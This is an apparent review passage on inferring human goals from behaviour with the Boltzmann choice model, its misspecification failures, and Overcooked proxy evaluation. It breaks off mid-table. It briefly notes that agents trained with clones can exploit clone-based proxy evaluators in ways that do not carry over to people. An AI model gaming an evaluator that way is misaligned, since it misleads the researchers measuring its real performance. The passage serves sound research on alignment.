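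The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 people around Pittsburgh. On trips the researchers had held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver actually took. A model that applied the Boltzmann formula one turn at a time matched 77.3%, and one that always predicted the fastest route matched 72.4%. Both versions of the formula therefore predicted real drivers' routes better than the fastest-route model did, though the two versions differed only slightly on this score.

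The two versions can disagree even when all the routes are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues describe three paths from A to B, two of which share a road before they fork. A person who chooses a whole trajectory takes each path a third of the time, while one who chooses turn by turn takes the separate path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. They consider this a flaw in the turn-by-turn version, because equally good paths should be equally likely. But the study by Bobu and colleagues suggests that the uneven split may be closer to what people do when the two forking paths are nearly the same.

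When actions have uncertain results, a person cannot directly choose a trajectory, so Ziebart and colleagues had to use an approximation. A later variant for this case, causal entropy maximisation, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping each choice unpredictable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists it among the three most common models in the field, along with the turn-by-turn Boltzmann formula and perfect choice.

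### Comparing two options

If the person has only two trajectories to choose from, the denominator has two terms, and the formula becomes

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta R(\xi_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)])}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means the person prefers the first to the second. With $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for scoring items from pairwise comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

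*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the rule to teach agents tasks from human judgments. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which clip showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to assign rewards so that the preferred clip tended to have the higher total, and the agent trained on those rewards. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same rule to self-driving cars, using people's judgments of which of two driving sequences is more ethical.

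Jeon and colleagues show that the formula can cover many other kinds of behaviour once researchers decide what the options were. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue, which suggests that its plan was worse than doing nothing. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown. People don't choose from an explicit list in these cases, so researchers have to guess which options the person considered, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

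### Why researchers adopted it

Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning looked for a reward that made the person's behaviour optimal. They had trouble when the person made mistakes, because there might be no sensible reward under which every action was best. The Boltzmann formula gives every option some probability, so a single mistake makes the true reward seem less likely without ruling it out.

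The formula is also easy to fit. With a weighted sum of features as the reward, the slope of the log probability is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(\xi) = \beta\Big[f(\xi) - \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi')\, f(\xi')\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the feature weights is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the chosen route and the average features the model predicts. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the fitting procedure raises the weight on motorways. When actions have predictable results, the search can't get stuck on a local peak, so it can continue until the predicted average matches the average over the routes drivers chose.

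$\beta$ is the only number researchers must set to describe how a person chooses. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat it as a measure of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They justify the exponential form by saying that it fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with", rather than by citing evidence about how people choose.

### Inferring a goal by Bayes' rule

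Ramachandran and Amir begin with a set of candidate rewards and give each a prior probability, which expresses how plausible it is before anyone has observed the person. They then use the Boltzmann formula to calculate the likelihood of the observed actions under each candidate. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior probability:

$$P(R \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) = \frac{P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)}{\sum_{R'} P(R')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R')}.$$

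The product multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions, and the denominator makes the posteriors add up to 1.

For example, an assistant might watch someone cook in a kitchen that accepts onion or tomato soup. The person makes tomato soup four times and onion soup once. The assistant considers three candidate rewards, gives each a prior of one third, and assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate reward | Probability of choosing tomato | Likelihood of the five choices | Posterior |
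|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato worth 2 more | 0.88 | 0.0717 | 69.5% |
| Both worth the same | 0.50 | 0.0313 | 30.3% |
| Onion worth 2 more | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.2% |

The assistant ends up fairly confident that the person prefers tomato soup, despite the one onion soup. If it had assumed that the person always chooses the soup they prefer, the onion soup would have ruled out a preference for tomato, and the four tomato soups would have ruled out a preference for onion. It would then have concluded that the person had no preference.

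The assistant can also use the posterior to decide how to act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it minimizes its expected loss by planning for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Here, tomato soup is ahead by about 1.4 in that average.

A realistic problem has too many candidates to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm moves randomly between neighbouring candidates, visiting the more probable ones more often, and then averages those it has visited. In their tests, it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method designed for perfect behaviour. However, both demonstrators were simulated. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

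### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose that a person has two routes to work. The quiet route is better for them by 2, but out of habit they take the busy one on 70% of days. An observer who knows nothing about the habit applies the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and looks for the difference in reward, $g$, that would explain the 70%:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}} = 0.7, \qquad g = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

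The observer concludes that the busy route is better by 0.85, when it is actually worse by 2. Watching for more days would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't correct it either, because for any $\beta$ above zero, the formula predicts that people take the better route more than half the time. An observer using the formula can therefore explain occasional mistakes as noise, but must infer that people prefer the route they usually take.

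The formula also treats the same mistake on different days as a series of separate accidents. If the quiet route is better by 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the chance of taking the busy route on a given day is about 0.119. The chance of taking it ten days in a row is then

$$0.119^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about 6 in 10 billion. If the busy route were better by 0.85, the chance would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, which is nearly 50 million times higher. Suppose that the observer was initially 99.9% sure of the true reward and gave the remaining 0.1% to the false one. After ten such days, the true reward would have a posterior of about 1 in 49,000, and the observer would in effect have discarded it.

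The person may have made only one mistake and repeated it. If they chose a route once, with the same 12% chance of choosing badly, and then stuck with it, the probability of ten trips on the bad route would also be 12%, and the observer would learn no more from all ten than from the first.

Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the probabilities of the person's choices by assuming that the person follows a fixed policy. Once an observer knows that policy, earlier choices don't help predict the next one. But the observer starts with only a candidate reward, and the Boltzmann formula turns each reward into exactly one policy. The model therefore cannot represent two people who want the same thing but have different habits.

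Allowing for more carelessness does not solve this. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when the better clip is obvious. With the same allowance, the chance of ten wrong routes in a row rises only to about 9 in a billion, because the model still assumes that each day's error is independent of the others.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show how the independence assumption also spoils predictions when the observer already knows the reward. Their example is a person who has walked to work by the same inferior route for four days. The Boltzmann model still predicts with high confidence that the person will take the best route on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan propose applying the formula to policies instead:

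$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi)),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Each observed action then makes some policies more probable and others less so, which lets the observer learn a habit without changing its view of what the person wants. In Overcooked, this version predicted people's moves far more accurately than the ordinary formula.

### Strong preferences and careful choices

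Even if people did choose exactly as the Boltzmann formula says, their choices could not reveal the size of their rewards. The formula contains $\beta$ and $Q$ only as a product. For any positive number $c$,

$$\beta\,Q(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{c} \times c\,Q(s,a),$$

so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing $\beta$ by 10 leaves every probability unchanged. The person who takes the busy route 70% of the time fits a difference of 0.85 with $\beta = 1$, a difference of 8.5 with $\beta = 0.1$, and a difference of 0.085 with $\beta = 10$. Someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly looks just like someone with a weak preference who chooses carefully, however long the observer watches.

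Researchers often resolve the ambiguity between $\beta$ and the scale of the reward by fixing $\beta$ at 1, as Ziebart and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues effectively did by leaving it out. This only sets the unit of reward. A Bayesian prior that favours rewards of a certain size can also resolve the ambiguity, but the inferred size then comes partly from the prior.

For many purposes the unit of reward doesn't matter. If $\beta$ stays the same across a person's choices, the choices still show which options they prefer and whether one difference in reward is twice another. Ramachandran and Amir point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that only has to pursue the inferred reward can ignore its scale.

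The scale does matter when an assistant has to weigh the inferred reward against something else. Suppose it could help the person take their preferred route, but with a penalty of 1 in the same units. Helping would be worthwhile if the routes differed in reward by 8.5, but not if they differed by 0.085. The same problem arises when an assistant serving two people has to decide whose preference is stronger.

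A researcher could try to estimate $\beta$ separately by giving the person a task with known rewards, such as cash payments. This works only if the person chooses equally carefully in both tasks and values only the payments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have no direct access to a real person's reward function, which makes it hard to check the accuracy of an inferred one. They therefore studied reward inference with simulated people, whose rewards they could set.

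## What happens to inferred goals when people choose differently

Because nobody can look up a real person's reward, researchers often test inverse reinforcement learning on simulated humans. They invent a reward $R^*$, have a simulated human act on it, and see whether the method recovers it. Often the simulated human chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the method assumes the same formula:

$$R^* \;\to\; a_1,\dots,a_n \text{ drawn from } P(a \mid s, R^*) \;\to\; P(R^* \mid a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

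This test uses the same $P$ to generate the actions and to infer the reward from them. Given enough actions, a sound algorithm should recover $R^*$ or a reward that leads to the same choices. If it does, the algorithm works, but the test doesn't measure whether people choose according to $P$.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated humans moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. An observer inferred the rewards and used them to plan a route. The researchers then scored the route by the true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

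| Simulated human | Observer assumes perfect choice | Observer assumes Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Overconfident about where a move will lead | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 90.7% |
| Boltzmann and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% |

If the researchers had tested each assumption only with the simulated human it describes, they would have reported 87.3% and 90.7%, and the two assumptions would have looked about equally good. In fact the assumption of perfect choice fails almost completely with the two humans in the table who choose partly at random. It did much better with some other random humans, earning 77.7% with one who was also short-sighted. The Boltzmann assumption loses less when it is wrong, at least in these grids. (Even the matched pairs fall short of 100%, partly because the observer used a neural network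 that plans only approximately.)

### Biases that help an observer who knows them

Chan and colleagues studied a wider range of biases, again with simulated humans. Experimenters can't assign a particular bias to a real participant, and participants' own reports of what they want may also be biased.

They built each simulated human by changing one part of the calculation that a perfect planner makes. Such a planner works out the value $V(s)$ of every situation by repeating the update

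$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

which adds the reward for the next step to the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Softening the maximum gives a Boltzmann-rational human. Changing the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives one who is too optimistic, or who believes they have more control over chance than they do. Lowering $\gamma$, or stopping after a few updates, gives one who is short-sighted.

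The observer began with $N$ equally likely candidate rewards and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is $-\log$ of the final probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and an observer that learns nothing scores $\log N$.

In small random environments, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which an observer who knew the bias inferred a person's goals better than it could from a perfect human. This contradicted the initial expectation that perfect humans would be the easiest to learn from.

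Perfect choices can hide how much a person values an option. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfect human always takes the second option, so the observer never learns which of the three values it has. A Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell the three cases apart. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ cannot do this, because a strong preference and a weaker one followed more consistently can produce the same choices.

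The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as guessing uniformly among them ($\log 4 \approx 1.386$). A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front when the reward gave enough weight to speed. Log loss then fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had narrowed the four rewards to two.

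### A short-sighted walk across the ice

Knowing a person's bias can help an observer infer their goals, but assuming Boltzmann choice instead can lead to large errors. Chan and colleagues illustrate both effects with a five-by-five grid of ice, where one move in five slips sideways and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Two squares each hold a whole-number reward from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible pairs of rewards.

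In one example, the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes around a hole to reach the far reward in both cases. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows about the short planning horizon can therefore work out what the near reward is worth, which they could not do by watching the perfect planner.

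In another example, the person plans at most four steps ahead. They walk to the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, since the person would otherwise have gone to the top.

The size of this error is easy to work out if distances and slips are left aside. Suppose that the top reward is worth 4, the bottom one is worth 1, and the observer starts by giving each of the 25 pairs a probability of 4%. An observer who knows that the person sees only the bottom reward learns from the walk that this reward is not zero. That removes five pairs and raises the true one to 5%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ calculates that a person with these rewards would go to the bottom with probability

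$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.047.$$

Over all 25 pairs, the corresponding probabilities add up to 12.5, so the true pair ends up with $0.047/12.5$, or about 0.4%.

| Observer | Probability of the true rewards | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 4% | 3.2 |
| Knows the person is short-sighted, after one walk | 5% | 3.0 |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice, after one walk | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice, after five identical walks | 1 in 21 million | 16.9 |

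The observer with the wrong model would have done better not to watch, and its inferences get worse the more it watches. Chan and colleagues found the same experimentally. When they replaced the correct model with the Boltzmann formula, the loss of accuracy was far greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases, and the observer's conclusions could be less accurate than its initial probabilities.

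The observer could avoid this without an exact model. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. It even helped to assume the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon for a human who discounted the future too steeply. However, each of these simulated humans had a single bias. People have several at once, including some that nobody has described, so getting the kind of bias roughly right is probably harder with them.

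### Options the person never considered

An observer can infer the wrong goals from a person who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly if the observer is wrong about which options the person considered. The formula's denominator sums over every option in a set $C$, and the observer has to guess what that set contains. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

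For this shopper, the set contained only one packet. The formula then gives

$$P(\text{flashy} \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_{\text{flashy}})}{\exp(\beta R_{\text{flashy}})} = 1$$

for every possible reward $R$, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper likes. With the second packet in the denominator, the same purchase counts as evidence against wanting more peanuts for less money.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in grids with patches of lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route among those it was considering, and a simulated robot inferred the reward from a different set of routes. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right set.

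Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch between the human's and the robot's sets of routes, which suggests that the robot's mistaken beliefs often didn't change its choice of route. Average regret depended heavily on how the sets differed. It was 0.228 when the robot's set contained all of the human's routes plus others, including one better than any of the human's. It was 2.059 when each set contained routes that the other lacked and only the robot's included the best route. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for much of the higher average.

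In the disastrous cases, the human had only poor routes to choose from and picked the least bad one. If that route was the worst of those the robot assumed were available, the robot inferred that the human had rejected every better one. In one case, it inferred that the human preferred long routes through lava, which was the opposite of the human's actual preference.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, so that it is likely to include whatever the person considered. This helps only if the person was weighing at least two options. Someone who considers only one option, and a poor one, can still appear to have picked the worst available, however many options the robot's set includes. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their sets at random, so their averages do not show how often people overlook options in practice.

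### Whether a nearly correct model is good enough

A person who plans four steps ahead behaves very differently from what the Boltzmann formula predicts. A more careful model might do better, but no model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, and give conditions under which the reward error stays small.

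They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $\pi^*$ gives the probabilities with which the person really chooses and $\tilde\pi$ the probabilities the observer assumes, the divergence in situation $s$ is

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree. If the person takes one of two routes 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, it is about 0.02.

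The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues show how to construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every situation and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible.

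In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1. The reward has one parameter, $\theta$, and favors low points when $\theta$ is near 0 and high points when it is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when $\theta$ is near 0 they give a tiny interval around the point 1 a billion times its usual weight. If the interval is narrow enough, the person will still rarely pick a point inside it, so the formula remains almost right. But if the only recorded choice is a point in that interval, the observer infers that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is near 0.

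Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to sit exactly where the recorded actions are. They rule it out with a condition on how the probability of an action depends on the reward. Roughly, as a parameter of the reward increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not send them back to vanilla. The exact condition is that the logarithm of each probability is strongly concave in the parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. When this holds for both the person and the model,

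$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The average on the right covers the situations the person actually reaches. With $c = 0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the typical error in the parameters is at most about 0.3. Because the left side is squared, halving this limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

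The condition can fail even for an ordinary, nearly perfect planner. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Hong and colleagues checked whether the reward error stayed small in practice. In three grids, simulated humans could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and set off for the goal too readily, while others undervalued the future and preferred the waypoint. As the researchers made either bias stronger, the divergence and the error in the inferred value of the goal rose together, with no sudden jumps.

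The researchers ran a test with human data from *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing pad. The reward parameter to be inferred was the pad's position, which the researchers knew. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. An observer who assumed they were piloting well would place the pad too close to where they crashed.

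The researchers fitted one clone to all ten people's recordings and treated it as the true human. They gave the observer a model that followed the clone with probability $\alpha$ and a nearly perfect pilot the rest of the time. As $\alpha$ rose, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

This shows that the reward error can shrink smoothly when the bias comes from people rather than an equation. But the demonstrator was still a fitted model. When $\alpha$ reached 1, the observer was using the same model that had generated the data, which makes the test circular again. It is also easier to improve a model by mixing in more of the correct one than to improve a model of real people, because a new model of people may fix one error and introduce another.

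The results of Hong and colleagues are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. Small errors in the model of how a person chooses usually do little harm to the inferred goals, but the Boltzmann formula describes a short-sighted person badly enough to do a great deal of harm.

### How far behaviour may depart from the model

Skalse and Abate ask which departures from a model are harmless even when they are large. Let $f$ be the assumed model, which turns a reward into behaviour, and let $g$ be the way the person really turns their reward $R^*$ into behaviour. After watching for an unlimited time, the observer settles on a reward $\hat R$ that explains what it has seen:

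$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, $\hat R$ may differ from $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether $\hat R$ is close enough to $R^*$. The weaker standard requires both to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires both to produce the same ranking of all policies.

For an observer that assumes Boltzmann choice, they prove that the weaker standard holds exactly when the person gives every action some chance and, in every situation, is most likely to take the best one:

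$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the true reward. The condition requires only that the person choose the action with the highest value more often than any other. If someone takes the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others less often, the observer still learns which action is best, even if the proportions don't fit a Boltzmann model. The condition fails for a commuter who takes the worse route on most days, and for the short-sighted walker on the ice.

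The stronger standard, a correct ranking of all the options, is met only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula, though possibly with a different $\beta$ from the one the observer assumes. Suppose three soups are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone who picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The observer correctly infers that the first is the favourite but ranks the third above the second, so when the first runs out, it serves the third even though the person would prefer the second.

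An observer can also infer the right order of the soups but the wrong gaps between them. Suppose the true gaps are equal and the person chooses the three soups 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An observer using $\beta = 1$ infers a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ between the first two soups and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ between the last two. It therefore predicts that the person would rather have the second soup for certain than toss a coin for the first or third, when the person would be indifferent.

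| Model the observer assumes | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | The best action is always the likeliest, and every action has some chance | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Perfect choice | Not under any departure | Never, even if the model is right |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | Under some departures, which are hard to describe in words | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |

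This agrees with the simulations by Shah and colleagues, in which the assumption of perfect choice was by far the more fragile. Researchers who know only that people usually do the best thing have good reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula, as long as they use the result to find the best policy and not to compare other policies.

All these guarantees assume that the observer knows how the person discounts the future and what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has either wrong, almost no natural model can guarantee even the best policies. This is a serious restriction, because researchers often choose the discount $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily. The proof concerns exact agreement, though, and Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount would usually give similar policies.

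Hong and colleagues have a bound for that case. If the person's discount is $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence between their policies is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With the five actions and top reward of 3 in their grids, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that guessed all five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The formula shows that the error disappears as the two discounts meet, but it is far too loose to say that an error of 0.01 is safe. The simulations are better evidence for that.

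### Whether behaviour can reveal the bias

Assuming the wrong bias does so much damage that an observer might try to learn the bias from the person's behaviour along with the reward, but different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The student may also enjoy writing through the night, in which case an assistant trying to help might delete the draft so that they can write it again.

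Shah and colleagues recount a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. Call the person's way of turning a reward into behaviour their planner, $D$, so that the observed policy is $\pi = D(R^*)$. For any other reward $R'$, define a planner $D'$ that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then

$$D'(R') = \pi = D(R^*),$$

and the pair $(D', R')$ fits everything the person does as well as the true pair. Watching for longer doesn't help, because both pairs predict the same actions for ever. A less artificial pair does just as well. A person who perfectly maximizes $R^*$ looks the same as one who perfectly minimizes $-R^*$, and an assistant that believed the second account would pursue the worst possible outcome.

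The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner. Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and further assumed either that the observer already knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly. They trained a neural network to model how the person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

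In the first version, the network trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards before the observer inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together. Averaged over all the simulated humans, the two versions earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the possible reward. An observer that assumed Boltzmann choice earned 79.7%, and one that assumed perfect choice earned 67.0%. Without either the known rewards or the initial training to imitate a perfect planner, the score fell to 2.6%, which is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

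Learning the bias introduced error because the network was only an approximate planner. With a perfect simulated human, the first version earned 86.9%, while an exact planner with no learned bias earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for simulated humans who were biased but not random, since the exact planner did at least as well with each of them. But with a Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses partly at random, the exact planner earned 8.7% and the learned one 91.4%, so the better method depends on how randomly people behave.

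These were all simulated humans who used the same planner in thousands of similar grids. Real people probably have different habits and biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. An observer who learned how someone chooses in tasks with known rewards could therefore misjudge what that person wants in other tasks.

### Boltzmann choice with a known reward

A game whose rules set the reward tests the Boltzmann formula more directly. The observer doesn't have to infer the reward, so any error must come from its assumptions about how people choose. Laidlaw and Dragan ran this test on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked together. They gave the formula the game's reward and used it to predict each player's next move in the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination layouts.

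In all three kitchens, neither the formula nor a self-play agent's policy predicted people better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if the formula can't explain what people do even when given the right reward, an observer who uses it to infer the reward will have to choose a wrong one.

The same family of models had predicted taxi drivers' routes fairly well in the study by Ziebart and colleagues, but those researchers had fitted the reward to the drivers' behaviour, so the reward could compensate for errors in the model of choice. In Overcooked the reward was fixed, and the errors showed up in the predictions. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a fitted reward is correct. The errors in Overcooked may not all come from the model of choice, however, since some players may have cared about things other than the score, such as keeping out of their partner's way.

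One problem is that the ordinary formula treats repeated mistakes as unrelated. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan found players who returned to the same situation several times in a game and made the same inferior move each time, while the formula kept predicting a different move.

The Boltzmann policy distribution, their version of the formula for whole policies, allows for such habits. The observer updates the probability of each policy after every move and predicts the next move by averaging over the policies:

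$$P(a_t \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t) = \sum_{\pi} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(\pi \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a player can carry onions round a ring by a short way or a long way, and has three possible policies: always go the short way, toss a coin, or always go the long way. If the policies' expected returns are 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, their starting probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The player then goes the long way four times. This rules out the first policy, and tossing a coin had only a 1 in 16 chance of producing four long trips in a row. The probability of the third policy rises to about 85%, and the observer predicts the long way next time with about 93% probability. An ordinary Boltzmann model in which the short way is worth 2 more than the long way would still give the long way a 12% probability.

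A real kitchen allows far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and a short list of random numbers and returns probabilities for the six actions. Each list of numbers gives a different policy. Training rewarded the network for producing policies that scored well and for making them varied. Laidlaw and Dragan then generated thousands of games from these policies and trained a second network to predict the next move from everything that had happened so far in the game.

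With real players, this model predicted moves nearly as well as a clone fitted to other people's games in the same kitchen. It was trained without human recordings, and its only information about each player was the moves they had made so far in a game of less than three minutes. This is strong evidence that much of what looks like error in Overcooked is habit, which an observer can learn quickly if its model allows for it.

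The evidence that training with the model produces better partners is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained some agents with partners drawn from the policy distribution and others with a Boltzmann-rational partner, then tested both with a human proxy fitted by behaviour cloning. The agents trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens, and nearly as well as agents trained with a clone. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that could not, even though the model's main advantage is that earlier moves carry information. No people played with any of these agents. Laidlaw and Dragan also left it to later work to test whether an observer who inverts the new model would infer people's goals more accurately.

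## Whether scores with a simulated partner predict results with people

Laidlaw and Dragan scored their finished agents only with a human proxy, not with people. Many studies of human-AI coordination do the same, while others use a proxy to choose which agents to test with people. In both cases, the researchers rely on the agents that do best with the proxy to do best with people too.

### Keeping the order of the agents

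A proxy can be useful even if its scores are wrong. If every agent scored 30 points less with the proxy than with people, the best agent with the proxy would still be the best with people. What matters is the order. For any two agents $A$ and $B$ that researchers want to compare, a good proxy satisfies

$$J(A, \text{proxy}) > J(B, \text{proxy}) \;\Rightarrow\; J(A, \text{people}) > J(B, \text{people}),$$

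where $J(A, \text{people})$ is $A$'s average score over the people it might play with. Screening requires less than this. A laboratory that takes the best three of ten agents to a human study can tolerate errors in the order, as long as the agent that suits people best is one of the three.

The order can change because people adapt to their partner and a fixed proxy does not. Suppose that agent A scores 100 with the proxy and agent B scores 80. People learn to work around each agent's habits, which gains them 5 points with A and 30 with B. With people, B wins by 110 to 105. If $s$ is an agent's score with the proxy and $g$ is what people gain by adapting to it, A stays ahead only if

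$$s_A - s_B > g_B - g_A.$$

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 25. If people gained only 15 points with B, A would still win 105 to 95, but its lead would be half what it was with the proxy. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suspected that something like this had reduced their clone-trained agent's lead. The gain can also be negative, since people sometimes give up on a partner they cannot understand.

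A proxy may also never do some things that people do. Yu and colleagues plotted games played by clones alongside recorded human games in three Overcooked kitchens, and the clones covered only part of the range of human play. They concluded that scores with these clones were not enough to fully compare methods. For example, suppose that one person in five insists on making tomato soup, while the clone always makes onion soup. One agent scores 100 with onion cooks and nothing with tomato cooks, and another scores 90 with both. The first agent scores higher with the clone but averages only 80 with people, compared with 90 for the second.

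Agents trained with a clone also have an unfair advantage when tested with a proxy fitted in the same way. Liang and colleagues used a proxy to score their other agents but not the clone-trained ones, because those agents can easily exploit the proxy in ways that don't carry over to people. To compare all the methods, they relied on their study with 80 people.

### Overcooked scores with a proxy and with people

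Few Overcooked studies have published enough results to compare how agents rank with a simulated partner and with people. The table below includes four, three of which appeared in earlier sections. The fourth, *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026), tested four existing agents with a model of human play and then with people.

| Study | Agents compared | With the proxy | With people | Outcome |
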